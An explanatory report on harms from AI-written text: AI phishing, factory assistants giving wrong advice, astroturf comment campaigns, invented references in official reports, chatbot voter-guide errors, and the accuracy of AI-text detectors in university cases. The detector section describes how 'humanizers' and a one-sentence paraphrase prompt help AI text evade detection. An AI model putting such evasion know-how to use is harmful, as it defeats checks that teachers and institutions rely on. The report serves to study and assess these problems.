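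The two studies also differ on whether people write better phishing emails than AI. In the 2024 study, the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while in the 2026 study people wrote to each recipient individually. Czybik and colleagues also used freely available models that ran on their own hardware, and they expect more capable models to do better.

These results apply only partly to factories. Click rates vary a great deal between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a test by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, where click rates for AI-written phishing exceeded 30 percent in some cases, particularly in smaller companies. Click rates also do not measure how often a fraudster would succeed in redirecting a supplier's money, which usually requires persuading someone to change a payment record and getting the transfer past an approver.

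### Assistants on the shop floor

A technician with a stopped machine may have to search long manuals and years of repair logs. Many AI assistants in factories speed this up with retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the company's documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

The answer can still be wrong if the right document is missing, the search finds instructions for a different machine, or the model misreads the passage. Instructions for the wrong machine are especially hard to catch because the answer may link to a genuine manual.

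In *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting* (2025), models turned plain-language questions about Bosch production lines into database queries. Giving the models more relevant context raised query accuracy by about 20 to 30 percent on average and reduced the risk of hallucination. But there is no reliable overall figure for factory assistants' accuracy. *FactoryLLM* (2026) points out that most studies use their own improvised questions and check the answers by hand, which makes their results difficult to compare.

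Studies with workers have mostly asked what they think of an assistant. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study at a detergent factory, where workers found the assistant easy to use and said it improved their access to information, but still preferred to learn from human experts when possible. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three people at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an equipment assistant's answers to six questions about operation, troubleshooting and safety. These opinions and ratings can help designers improve an assistant, but they do not measure how often a worker would follow a wrong answer.

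The closest evidence on wrong advice comes from the planted-error study of people learning statistics. Suppose a factory's AI assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 95 percent right. If technicians reported only about 15 percent of the errors, as those learners did, about 42 of the 50 wrong answers would go unreported. Experienced technicians would probably do better, as the more knowledgeable learners did. New employees, who have the most reason to ask, would be at greater risk.

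In another experiment, students learned to distrust a consistently wrong chatbot only when they saw the correct answers afterwards. Factory work sometimes provides this feedback. If an assistant misdiagnoses a fault, the machine won't restart, and the technician soon finds out. But a bolt tightened to the wrong setting on the assistant's advice may hold for months. Technicians could therefore come to trust an assistant on quick repairs and then be misled about more dangerous problems that take longer to appear.

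Stating uncertainty and linking to sources may help technicians catch wrong advice, but the evidence for both measures comes from outside factories. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Technicians who see the same warning every day, however, might start to ignore it. News readers checked sources more often when a notice disclosed AI use, but a source link helps only if the technician opens it and confirms that the page covers the right machine. A company could test both measures in a simulated repair by planting errors in the assistant's answers and counting how many technicians act on them.

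### Checks that work without identifying AI text

The most useful protection against payment fraud is to confirm new bank details through a second channel, which works however convincing the email is. The advice in the 中央社 press release is to call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract or the company's own records, never one given in the email. The company should make the call itself, since a fraudster can phone it with a cloned voice. One person should confirm the new account and another should approve the payment, especially when the sum is large.

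Checking requests to change bank details by phone is cheap. If each call costs $5 in staff time and a successful fraud costs $123,000, the American average, the calls pay for themselves by preventing one fraud in about every 25,000 requests.

Email filters are less dependable. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one of 3,949. AI can do better. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But with only 18 legitimate emails tested, the true false positive rate could still be around 15 percent, which would be unworkable in a busy office. A fraudulent request to change bank details can also have the same wording as a genuine one. Technical checks on the sender's domain do not solve this, because a fraudster can register a lookalike domain that passes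 them.

Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting what each account can access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures reduce the damage from a stolen password but would not necessarily prevent a fraud like the one at Orion, where an employee made the transfers and nobody broke into the company's systems.

A company can restrict a shop-floor assistant's searches to approved documents and remove outdated versions. The assistant in *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), for example, bases its answers on a selected collection of safety information. This reduces the risk from bad documents, but the model can still misread a good one.

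Dangerous steps, such as disconnecting a machine from its power supply before a repair, need approval from a qualified person. This recommendation is based more on how errors arise than on factory trials. The approver should consult the original manual, because someone who reads only the chatbot's answer can repeat the mistake made in Singapore, where approving the payment did not involve checking the account number.

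## AI-written comments, reports and voting information in public services

Machine-written text has caused problems in residents' letters to legislators and comments on proposed rules, in the plans governments publish and the reports they commission, and in chatbot answers about when to vote and who is on the ballot. In some of the best-known cases, however, nobody has proved that a machine wrote the text. More and more people are asking chatbots these voting questions.

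### Letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer letters from a language model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3 used these as examples to write new letters on the same issues. A program sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's.

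Legislators answered the AI letters about 2 percentage points less often than the students' letters. Response rates showed no detectable difference on guns, health and education, but the gap was about 4 points on the other three issues. With about 16,000 letters of each kind, the overall gap is probably not due to chance, so a few offices may have noticed oddities, such as a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father.

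Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible. This is a fairly weak test, since staff can reply politely without reading closely, and a reply doesn't mean that a vote has changed. The students were not writing as genuine constituents, so the experiment compared two kinds of invented letter. The human-written letters were slightly more likely to get a reply.

Language models make it easy to vary the wording of mass-produced comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers. One campaign generated more than 8 million of them, and a student on the other side used a script to send 7 million. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total, so the manipulation was easy to spot.

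### Twenty thousand emails to an air regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but these rules drew more than 20,000 opposing emails. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

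Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. The headline presents AI authorship as fact, but the article says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district never reached a definite conclusion.

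The evidence that some people had not consented is better, but thin. District staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample of the people named, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They were not a random sample, because someone surprised by the question may be more likely to answer it, or more likely to take it for spam.

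Takemura reports that staff also noticed several emails under different names coming from a single CiviClick address. That could happen when a platform submits comments for willing supporters. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, which suggests that nobody had read the email carefully.

The organisers say the campaign was genuine. Klink told the Los Angeles Times that CiviClick had informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to write to the board. He added that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Before the controversy, Clevinger said in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, that his company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. Twenty thousand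 emails would be a response rate of about 4 percent, so the total alone is no reason to think CiviClick invented the senders.

It is uncertain whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in the sponsored article that CiviClick's work made "the ultimate difference". But he and Clevinger were promoting their services, so they had reason to exaggerate, as the Russian operators did in reports to their superiors. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, a court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost. The vote was close enough that the emails or any of these other factors could have decided it.

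Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Takemura describes two North Carolina county commissioners who answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick had also worked on that campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments submitted in their names against new air rules. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company sent the regulator at least 85 emails on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the council's campaign, but the council did not explain what the money was for. Regulatory staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule phasing out gas water heaters.

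The role of AI is disputed here too. Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction* withdrew a statement that another Bay Area group, the Common Sense Coalition, had used AI. The coalition had hired a company that advertises AI, but the coalition says its own campaign used none. In all the complaints, people found their names on messages they did not write, and a campaign can produce such messages with an ordinary form letter.

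### A law against fake participants

Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked for a formal investigation. "Astroturf" means fake grassroots support. California also passed a law that September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Residents may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than a person ordinarily would.

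That exception protects a real benefit. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, points out that AI can help people with disabilities take part. It also describes Objector, a British service that checks planning applications for grounds to object and drafts an objection letter. Its founders had spent hundreds of hours on their own objection. Planning officials may dread the extra letters, but they come from residents who hold those views.

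The law is less useful against the conduct seen in California. If CiviClick's denial is true, the new ban would not have covered its emails, regardless of how many people had not agreed to them, and prosecutors would need to rely on other laws. The law also allows agencies to check submissions with the detection tools that large AI companies must provide. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, so they would not help with emails. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would make participation harder without doing much to prevent fraud. The committee's amendments added the exception for residents, which addresses the concern about participation better than the concern about fraud.

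A simpler remedy is to ask each sender to confirm a comment when it arrives, for example by clicking a link. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the text is, though a determined campaign could get around it by using email addresses it controls. Asking senders afterwards produced few answers. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and a check that every sender is human. Each extra step will put off some genuine residents, and Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, favours light checks such as asking for a ZIP code.

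Officials can also give less weight to the number of letters they receive. Kreps and Kriner suggest opinion polls and town meetings as better ways to learn what the public thinks.

### Invented references in official reports

Governments publish unreliable text as well as receive it. In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for its schools that was more than 400 pages long. CBC News reported the following month that at least 15 of the sources cited in the plan did not exist. One was *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a 2008 film from the National Film Board of Canada. The board never made the film, but the same citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a made-up example.

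Academics who could not find the sources suspected that a language model had written the citations. That is a reasonable guess, because a model can reproduce a citation from its training text without any record of whether the work exists. But nobody has proved it, and a careless person could also have copied the example. The plan called for schools to teach the responsible use of AI. The province's education department acknowledged a small number of possible errors in the citations and said it would correct the online version.

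In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write it. Chris Rudge, who studies welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He then found other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and told the press.

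In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. But Rudge told the Guardian that in some places several new references had replaced a single false one, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. This is a good inference, because a writer who had drawn a claim from a book could correct the citation by finding that book again and should not need several others.

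An editor could have caught the invented references by looking up each one before publication. It takes much longer to find a real reference that does not support its claim, so invented references may be only the most visible mistakes in such reports.

### Voter guides before the 2026 midterms

When a citizen asks a chatbot a question, no editor sees the answer. Some governments have run chatbots themselves. New York City launched one for business owners in 2023, and in March 2024 the news site The Markup found that it wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. It also told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings.

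Most people who want information about voting use a commercial chatbot. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported "a nearly 48-percent error rate" in a Washington Post review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. Schaul and Duncan (2026) explain in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that the 48 percent is the share of guides that did not say which congressional district the address was in.

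The Post asked six popular chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every county in the United States. It analysed just over 3,000 guides, or about one per county, so each chatbot probably handled about 500 addresses. Every address is in one congressional district, which elects one member of the House of Representatives, so the reporters could check whether a guide named the right district. About 41 percent of the guides did, about 11 percent named the wrong district and 48 percent named none. Among the guides that named a district, 22 percent named the wrong one.

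Leaving out a voter's district makes a guide less useful, but naming the wrong one leads the voter to study candidates they cannot vote for. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Kalai and colleagues found the same trade-off between wrong answers and missing ones when they had models abstain from questions they answered inconsistently.

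The reporters found other errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. Claude said two people were running for the Senate in Wyoming when they were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and said its congressman, Steny Hoyer, was running again, although he had announced his retirement in January.

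Some mistakes came from websites that were largely AI-generated. ChatGPT placed a Georgia county in the wrong district because it relied on myvotega.com, whose owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." Propagandists exploit the same reliance on poor sources when they plant text for chatbots to repeat, but nobody in this case was trying to deceive anyone.

The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for a non-profit, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote in October were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 percent, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

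NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on subjects covered by 12 partisan websites that pose as local news. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), the chatbots cited such a site in 48.2 percent of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan. The rate is probably lower for ordinary political questions, which these sites may not have covered. Some of the cited articles may be accurate.

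| Chatbot | Wrong or outdated on voting (Dewey Square) | Wrong district (Washington Post) | Cited a partisan site (NewsGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 33% | over 20% | 50.0% |
| Copilot | about 25% | – | 54.2% |
| ChatGPT | about 10% | among the lowest | 70.8% |

ChatGPT did best of the three on voting rules and worst on sources, so a single score can't show which chatbot is best for voters. The percentages also go out of date quickly because companies change their products, sometimes in response to the test. Amazon stopped Alexa+ from making voter guides after the Post contacted it, and OpenAI also seemed to change how ChatGPT handled such requests.

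The other companies mostly described their safeguards. Google said that AI Mode checks its claims against trusted data. Anthropic and OpenAI cited their partnerships with Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies official voting information, though Schaul and Duncan note that these had not prevented serious errors. Microsoft said it would look into the results. The findings NPR published included the Dewey Square audit and a test in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of these findings.

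It is unclear how many voters saw such errors. The Post cites a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of voters had asked a chatbot. The first question was broader, and some people may have counted the AI summaries above search results. Even 8 percent is several million people, but none of these audits measured whether the errors led anyone to miss a deadline or vote differently.

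### Who could have caught the errors

Only the comment campaigns set out to influence a decision. Their organisers wanted the rules to fail, which is lawful, but they may have done wrong by using people's names without asking. Deloitte had no apparent reason to want false references in its review, and the errors in the voter guides did not come from an instruction to favour a candidate, as they might with a chatbot built to persuade. A ban on deception would therefore help somewhat against a dishonest campaign but not against the other two problems.

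The errors also differed in who could notice them. Rudge could expose the Deloitte report because it was public and he knew the field. A resident whose name is used on an email to a regulator would recognize it as false, but normally never sees it. Only the voter sees a chatbot's answer, and they asked because they did not know it. Such errors come to light mainly through systematic testing like the Post's.

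For reports, a government can require contractors to disclose their use of AI and supply a copy or link for every source, and withhold payment until somebody has checked the sources. For voting questions, it is better for a chatbot to look up the answer in election office records or send the voter to the official page than to generate an answer itself. Those records already match each address to a district and a ballot. Companies have reason to make this change before an election rather than fix mistakes as journalists report them. Australia could replace a faulty report three months later, but a voter who has missed a registration deadline usually has to wait for the next election.

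## Software that guesses whether a text is AI-written

A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. After ChatGPT appeared, universities adopted detectors to enforce their rules on essays and exams. Some have used the scores as evidence against students, several of whom have gone to court.

### Cases at Yale, Minnesota and Adelphi

In spring 2024 Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur, took a four-hour final exam at the Yale School of Management. The exam was open-book but banned the internet and AI. A teaching assistant noticed that his answers were 30 pages long, while almost all the others were under 20, according to Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*. A professor then ran the text through GPTZero, a commercial detector, which rated several answers as probably AI-written. eDiscovery Today's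 *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the professor also found substantial overlap between one answer and ChatGPT's answer to the same question. Rignol had done relatively badly on the question where AI helped least.

Yale suspended him for a year on a different ground, "not being forthcoming". It had asked him repeatedly for the Word file behind the PDF he submitted, but he didn't explain until his hearing in November that he had used Apple Pages. He supplied the Pages file an hour after the hearing, and the school's Honor Committee found him liable for not being forthcoming that evening. Later that month it decided that he had also broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

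Rignol says that he wrote the answers himself, that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers and that Yale wanted to punish him for his conservative views. He sued in February 2025. The judge refused to reinstate him in time to graduate with his class, because Rignol had not shown that waiting would do him irreparable harm. In August 2026 the case still seemed far from trial, and no court had ruled on whether he used AI.

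Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an exam in August 2024 that also banned AI. The four faculty members who graded it suspected that he had used a chatbot. One of them put the questions to an AI program and got answers similar to Yang's. According to the law firm Steptoe, his answers also differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas that his classes had not covered. A hearing panel unanimously concluded that he had more likely than not used AI, and ordered his expulsion. Brown (2026) explains in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and did not rely on detection software. The panel also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

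Yang denies using AI and accuses his professors of a "conspiracy." He also lost his student visa, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. MPR News' *'A death penalty'* (2025) quotes his description of the punishment in its title. A federal court dismissed one of his lawsuits in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. Yang had objected that the university admitted unreliable evidence, including a score for the probability of AI use. The court held that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, a standard that is easier to meet than proving the case again.

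Detection software played a larger part in a case at Adelphi University in New York. Software from Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism checker, gave a student's essay an AI score of 100 percent. The university found him guilty of misconduct and rejected his appeal. In January 2026 a state court held that the finding was without merit because Adelphi had not considered his evidence. Like the Minnesota rulings, this one concerned fair procedure and did not settle how accurate detectors are.

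Evidence other than a detector's score can be weak too. Two good answers to the same exam question will overlap whoever wrote them, so a student's resemblance to ChatGPT's answer means little unless the other students' answers resemble ChatGPT's less. Most readers do little better than guessing when they judge whether a text is AI-written, though some people who often use chatbots for writing are very accurate, so a panel that trusts its graders needs to know how accurate they are. Yang's irrelevant sources and the change from his earlier writing are better evidence because they concern his own work.

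### Classifiers trained on examples

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to tell AI-written texts from human ones. The developer collects texts by language models and texts by people, many of them written before ChatGPT existed. A neural network scores how likely each text is to be AI-written, and training adjusts the network slightly when the score is wrong. After a very large number of examples, the network responds to patterns of wording and structure that differ between the two groups. The developer then picks a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI texts.

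The result depends heavily on the training examples. If the human texts were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI texts mostly essays, the network might just learn to recognise essays. Pangram's developers avoid this by having a model write a counterpart to each human text, on the same subject and of similar length. They then run the classifier over large collections of human writing, generate AI counterparts for the texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, and retrain it. GPTZero began in January 2023 as a simple test of how predictable a text was, and its developers later added a trained classifier.

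Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEyeDE* that classifiers do well on texts like those in their training data, but often do worse on unfamiliar subjects and on text from models missing from that data. Classifiers also give an accused student little evidence to dispute. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, compares them with the plagiarism software he used to build. A hearing can examine the source and publication date of a copied paragraph, but a detector's score comes with neither.

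### Tests of predictability

The second method needs no labelled examples. Language models favour likely tokens, so their text tends to be unusually predictable to the model that generated it and, to a lesser degree, to other models.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two models to test whether a passage is AI-written. A language model calculates how probable the passage is, and another model makes many copies, replacing a few short phrases in each. The software then compares the original's probability with the average for the copies. Machine-written text sits near a peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, whereas changes to human-written text raise its probability about as often as they lower it.

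Programs use the logarithm of the probability, a negative number that gets closer to zero as the text becomes more predictable. In an invented example, an essay scores −210 and its altered copies average −225. The gap of 15 suggests that AI wrote it. Another essay scores −260 and its copies average −262, and the smaller gap of 2 suggests that a person wrote it. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, is much faster because it samples alternative tokens at each position instead of rewriting the text.

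Binoculars, published by Hans and colleagues in 2024, deals with a different difficulty. A chatbot asked for a story about a capybara astronomer will produce surprising words because the request was surprising, and a test of predictability alone may take the story for human work. Binoculars therefore uses two closely related models. It measures how surprising the text is to the first model, then how surprising the second model's predictions for the same passage are to the first, and divides one by the other:

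score = surprise at the actual text ÷ surprise at the second model's predictions

One detection method takes the ratio of two numbers: how hard the text's words are for one language model to predict, and how hard a second model's word choices would be for the first to predict. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. A person's word choices tend to be harder for the first model to predict than the second model's, which raises the ratio, so a low ratio suggests that the text is AI-written.

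Both methods have trouble with stock phrases, which people and models both use. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that most of the useful evidence is in the least predictable tokens. Their detector scores only the least predictable 15 percent or so. In one test on news text, human and AI writing differed 3.5 times as much at the unpredictable tokens as at the others.

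### How accurate current detectors are

The best commercial classifiers have become very accurate on unedited text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. It stayed accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text from "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to evade detection. Only Pangram could keep false positives below 0.5 percent and still catch AI text well. They used writing such as news, reviews and résumés, so the results may not apply to student essays. Developers of humanizers can also adapt their tools to any detector they can test against.

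Guo and colleagues give recent figures for predictability tests. They took 150 human-written scientific texts and had a model continue each one from its first 30 tokens. People outside OpenAI and Google can't see the token probabilities in GPT-5 or Gemini, so the tests scored every text with GPT-J, a much older open model. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

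| Detector | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 text, paraphrased by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lastde++ | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty++ (Guo and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The original DetectGPT averaged only 0.71 on a set of mostly older models when it had to rely on GPT-J's probabilities.

An AUROC of 0.94 sounds better than it is for a university, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would falsely accuse a large share of students. Suppose the scores of human and AI texts each follow a bell curve of the same width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would then catch only about 45 percent of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. At 0.82 it would catch about 15 percent, and at 0.78 about 10 percent. (This is a rough calculation, not one from the paper.)

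**Edited text** is the hardest case for these tests. A single paraphrase by GPT-5, which a student can request with a one-sentence prompt, lowered the AUROC of every method by more than 0.1. Steptoe cites a 2025 study by Murdock and Tadinada which concluded that detection tools cannot reliably identify AI-rewritten scientific text. Even when a flag is accurate about the wording, it doesn't show whose ideas the essay contains, because the student may have written the draft and had a chatbot correct the grammar.

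A short text gives a detector fewer tokens to average, so a few unusual word choices can change the result. Guo and colleagues tested passages of 50 to 150 words and warn that performance can fall on very short passages. Subject also matters, and none of the methods they tried on financial texts written by GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.80.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The researchers ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61 percent of them on average. The same detectors were accurate on essays by native speakers. Much of the difference arises because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions, and many early detectors treated predictable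 text as machine text. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12 percent.

People still cite the figure as if it described current software. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) opens with it, and Goldbach repeats it from that paper. But developers have rebuilt their detectors since 2023, and GPTZero reports that a later version wrongly flags only one of the same 91 essays, or about 1 percent. With so few essays, the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The essays are also public, so a developer can get its software to classify them correctly without fixing the problem for other writers.

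Newer evidence suggests that some bias remains. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites two 2025 studies that found detectors biased against students whose first language is not English. The 61 percent figure is out of date, but that doesn't mean every detector now treats these students equally. The risk of bias is probably greatest with tests that rely only on how predictable the text is. A university could check its own detector by running it on essays that native and non-native students submitted before 2022, since almost none of them can be AI-written.

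Rignol's complaint about GPTZero is therefore plausible in general but hard to assess in his case, because bias in the software could explain its score but not the length of his exam.

### Why a low error rate still produces false accusations

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest makes 900 correct accusations and 90 false ones. One flagged student in eleven is innocent. The result depends on how common AI use is, which is called the base rate:

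| AI-written essays among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

A flag is least trustworthy in a class where hardly anyone cheats, since nearly every essay is then a chance for a false alarm.

Turnitin analysed 148,547 pieces of student work at Washington State University in autumn 2024. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, calculates that at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the low end of the company's own estimate, the software would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them. This figure is slightly too high because it assumes that humans wrote every paper. If AI wrote a tenth of them, the number would be about 1,337. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings about AI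 use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence except a detector's score.

The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. A student who submits 40 honest essays, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being falsely flagged, has a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A detector that wrongly flags an essay because of the student's style will probably do so again, so a few students may face repeated accusations while most face none.

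Many disciplinary panels, like the one in Minnesota, ask only whether misconduct is more likely than not. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays were AI-written, a flagged essay would have about a 91 percent chance of being one of them. A flag alone would easily meet the panel's standard, yet the university would still punish 90 innocent students. Every standard of proof allows some mistakes, and ignoring detectors would let 900 students cheat unpunished. These are reasons to accept some false accusations, but weighing them requires knowing the detector's error rates and how many students cheat, and the university usually knows neither. The acceptable error rate also depends on the penalty. A rate that is tolerable for asking a student to discuss an essay is hard to defend for expelling one.

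A score is more useful when there is already a separate reason for suspicion. If half of the students whom teachers suspect really used AI, the same detector would flag, on average, 90 guilty students and one innocent student among every 200 suspects. But if a teacher is suspicious because the prose is formal and even, and the software responds to the same features, the score adds little to the teacher's impression. The length of Rignol's exam was at least a different kind of clue from GPTZero's score.

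Washington State cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026 and still bars cases that rest on a detector alone. Waterloo had dropped it in September 2025. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes Yale's own teaching centre as saying that it "doesn't endorse the use of AI detection software". Steptoe advises universities that still use detectors to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, and to let the student challenge the software's reliability. Drafts, a file's version history and a conversation about the essay's argument are more informative at that stage. Yale's request for Rignol's original file was therefore sensible, even though a dispute over the file's format then drew attention away from who wrote the answers.

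### A theoretical limit and the reply to it

Better software may not solve the problem if models come to write exactly as people do. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on the performance of any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of text differ. For any set of possible texts, there is some chance that an AI text belongs to it and some chance that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if the model and people are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text.

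The proof uses the fact that the texts a detector flags form such a collection, so the detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If it wrongly flags a share x of human texts, it catches at most a share x + TV of AI texts, capped at 1. The AUROC is the average true positive rate over x from 0 to 1, so averaging this upper limit gives the formula.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, even the best possible detector would catch no more than 21 percent of the AI texts.

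Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to one sample at a time, and that more text makes detection possible again unless the human and AI sources are identical. Suppose a test flags 60 percent of AI passages and 40 percent of human ones, the largest gap possible at TV = 0.2. The test is nearly useless on one passage. Taking the majority result from 101 independent passages by the same source would correctly identify about 98 percent of AI sources and wrongly flag about 2 percent of human ones.

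The reply is mathematically sound, but it applies better to platforms than to teachers. A platform examining an account with hundreds of posts has plenty of samples. A teacher has one essay, whose sentences are not independent of one another, and the student may have used AI only for that essay. Longer essays help, but less than the calculation for independent passages suggests.

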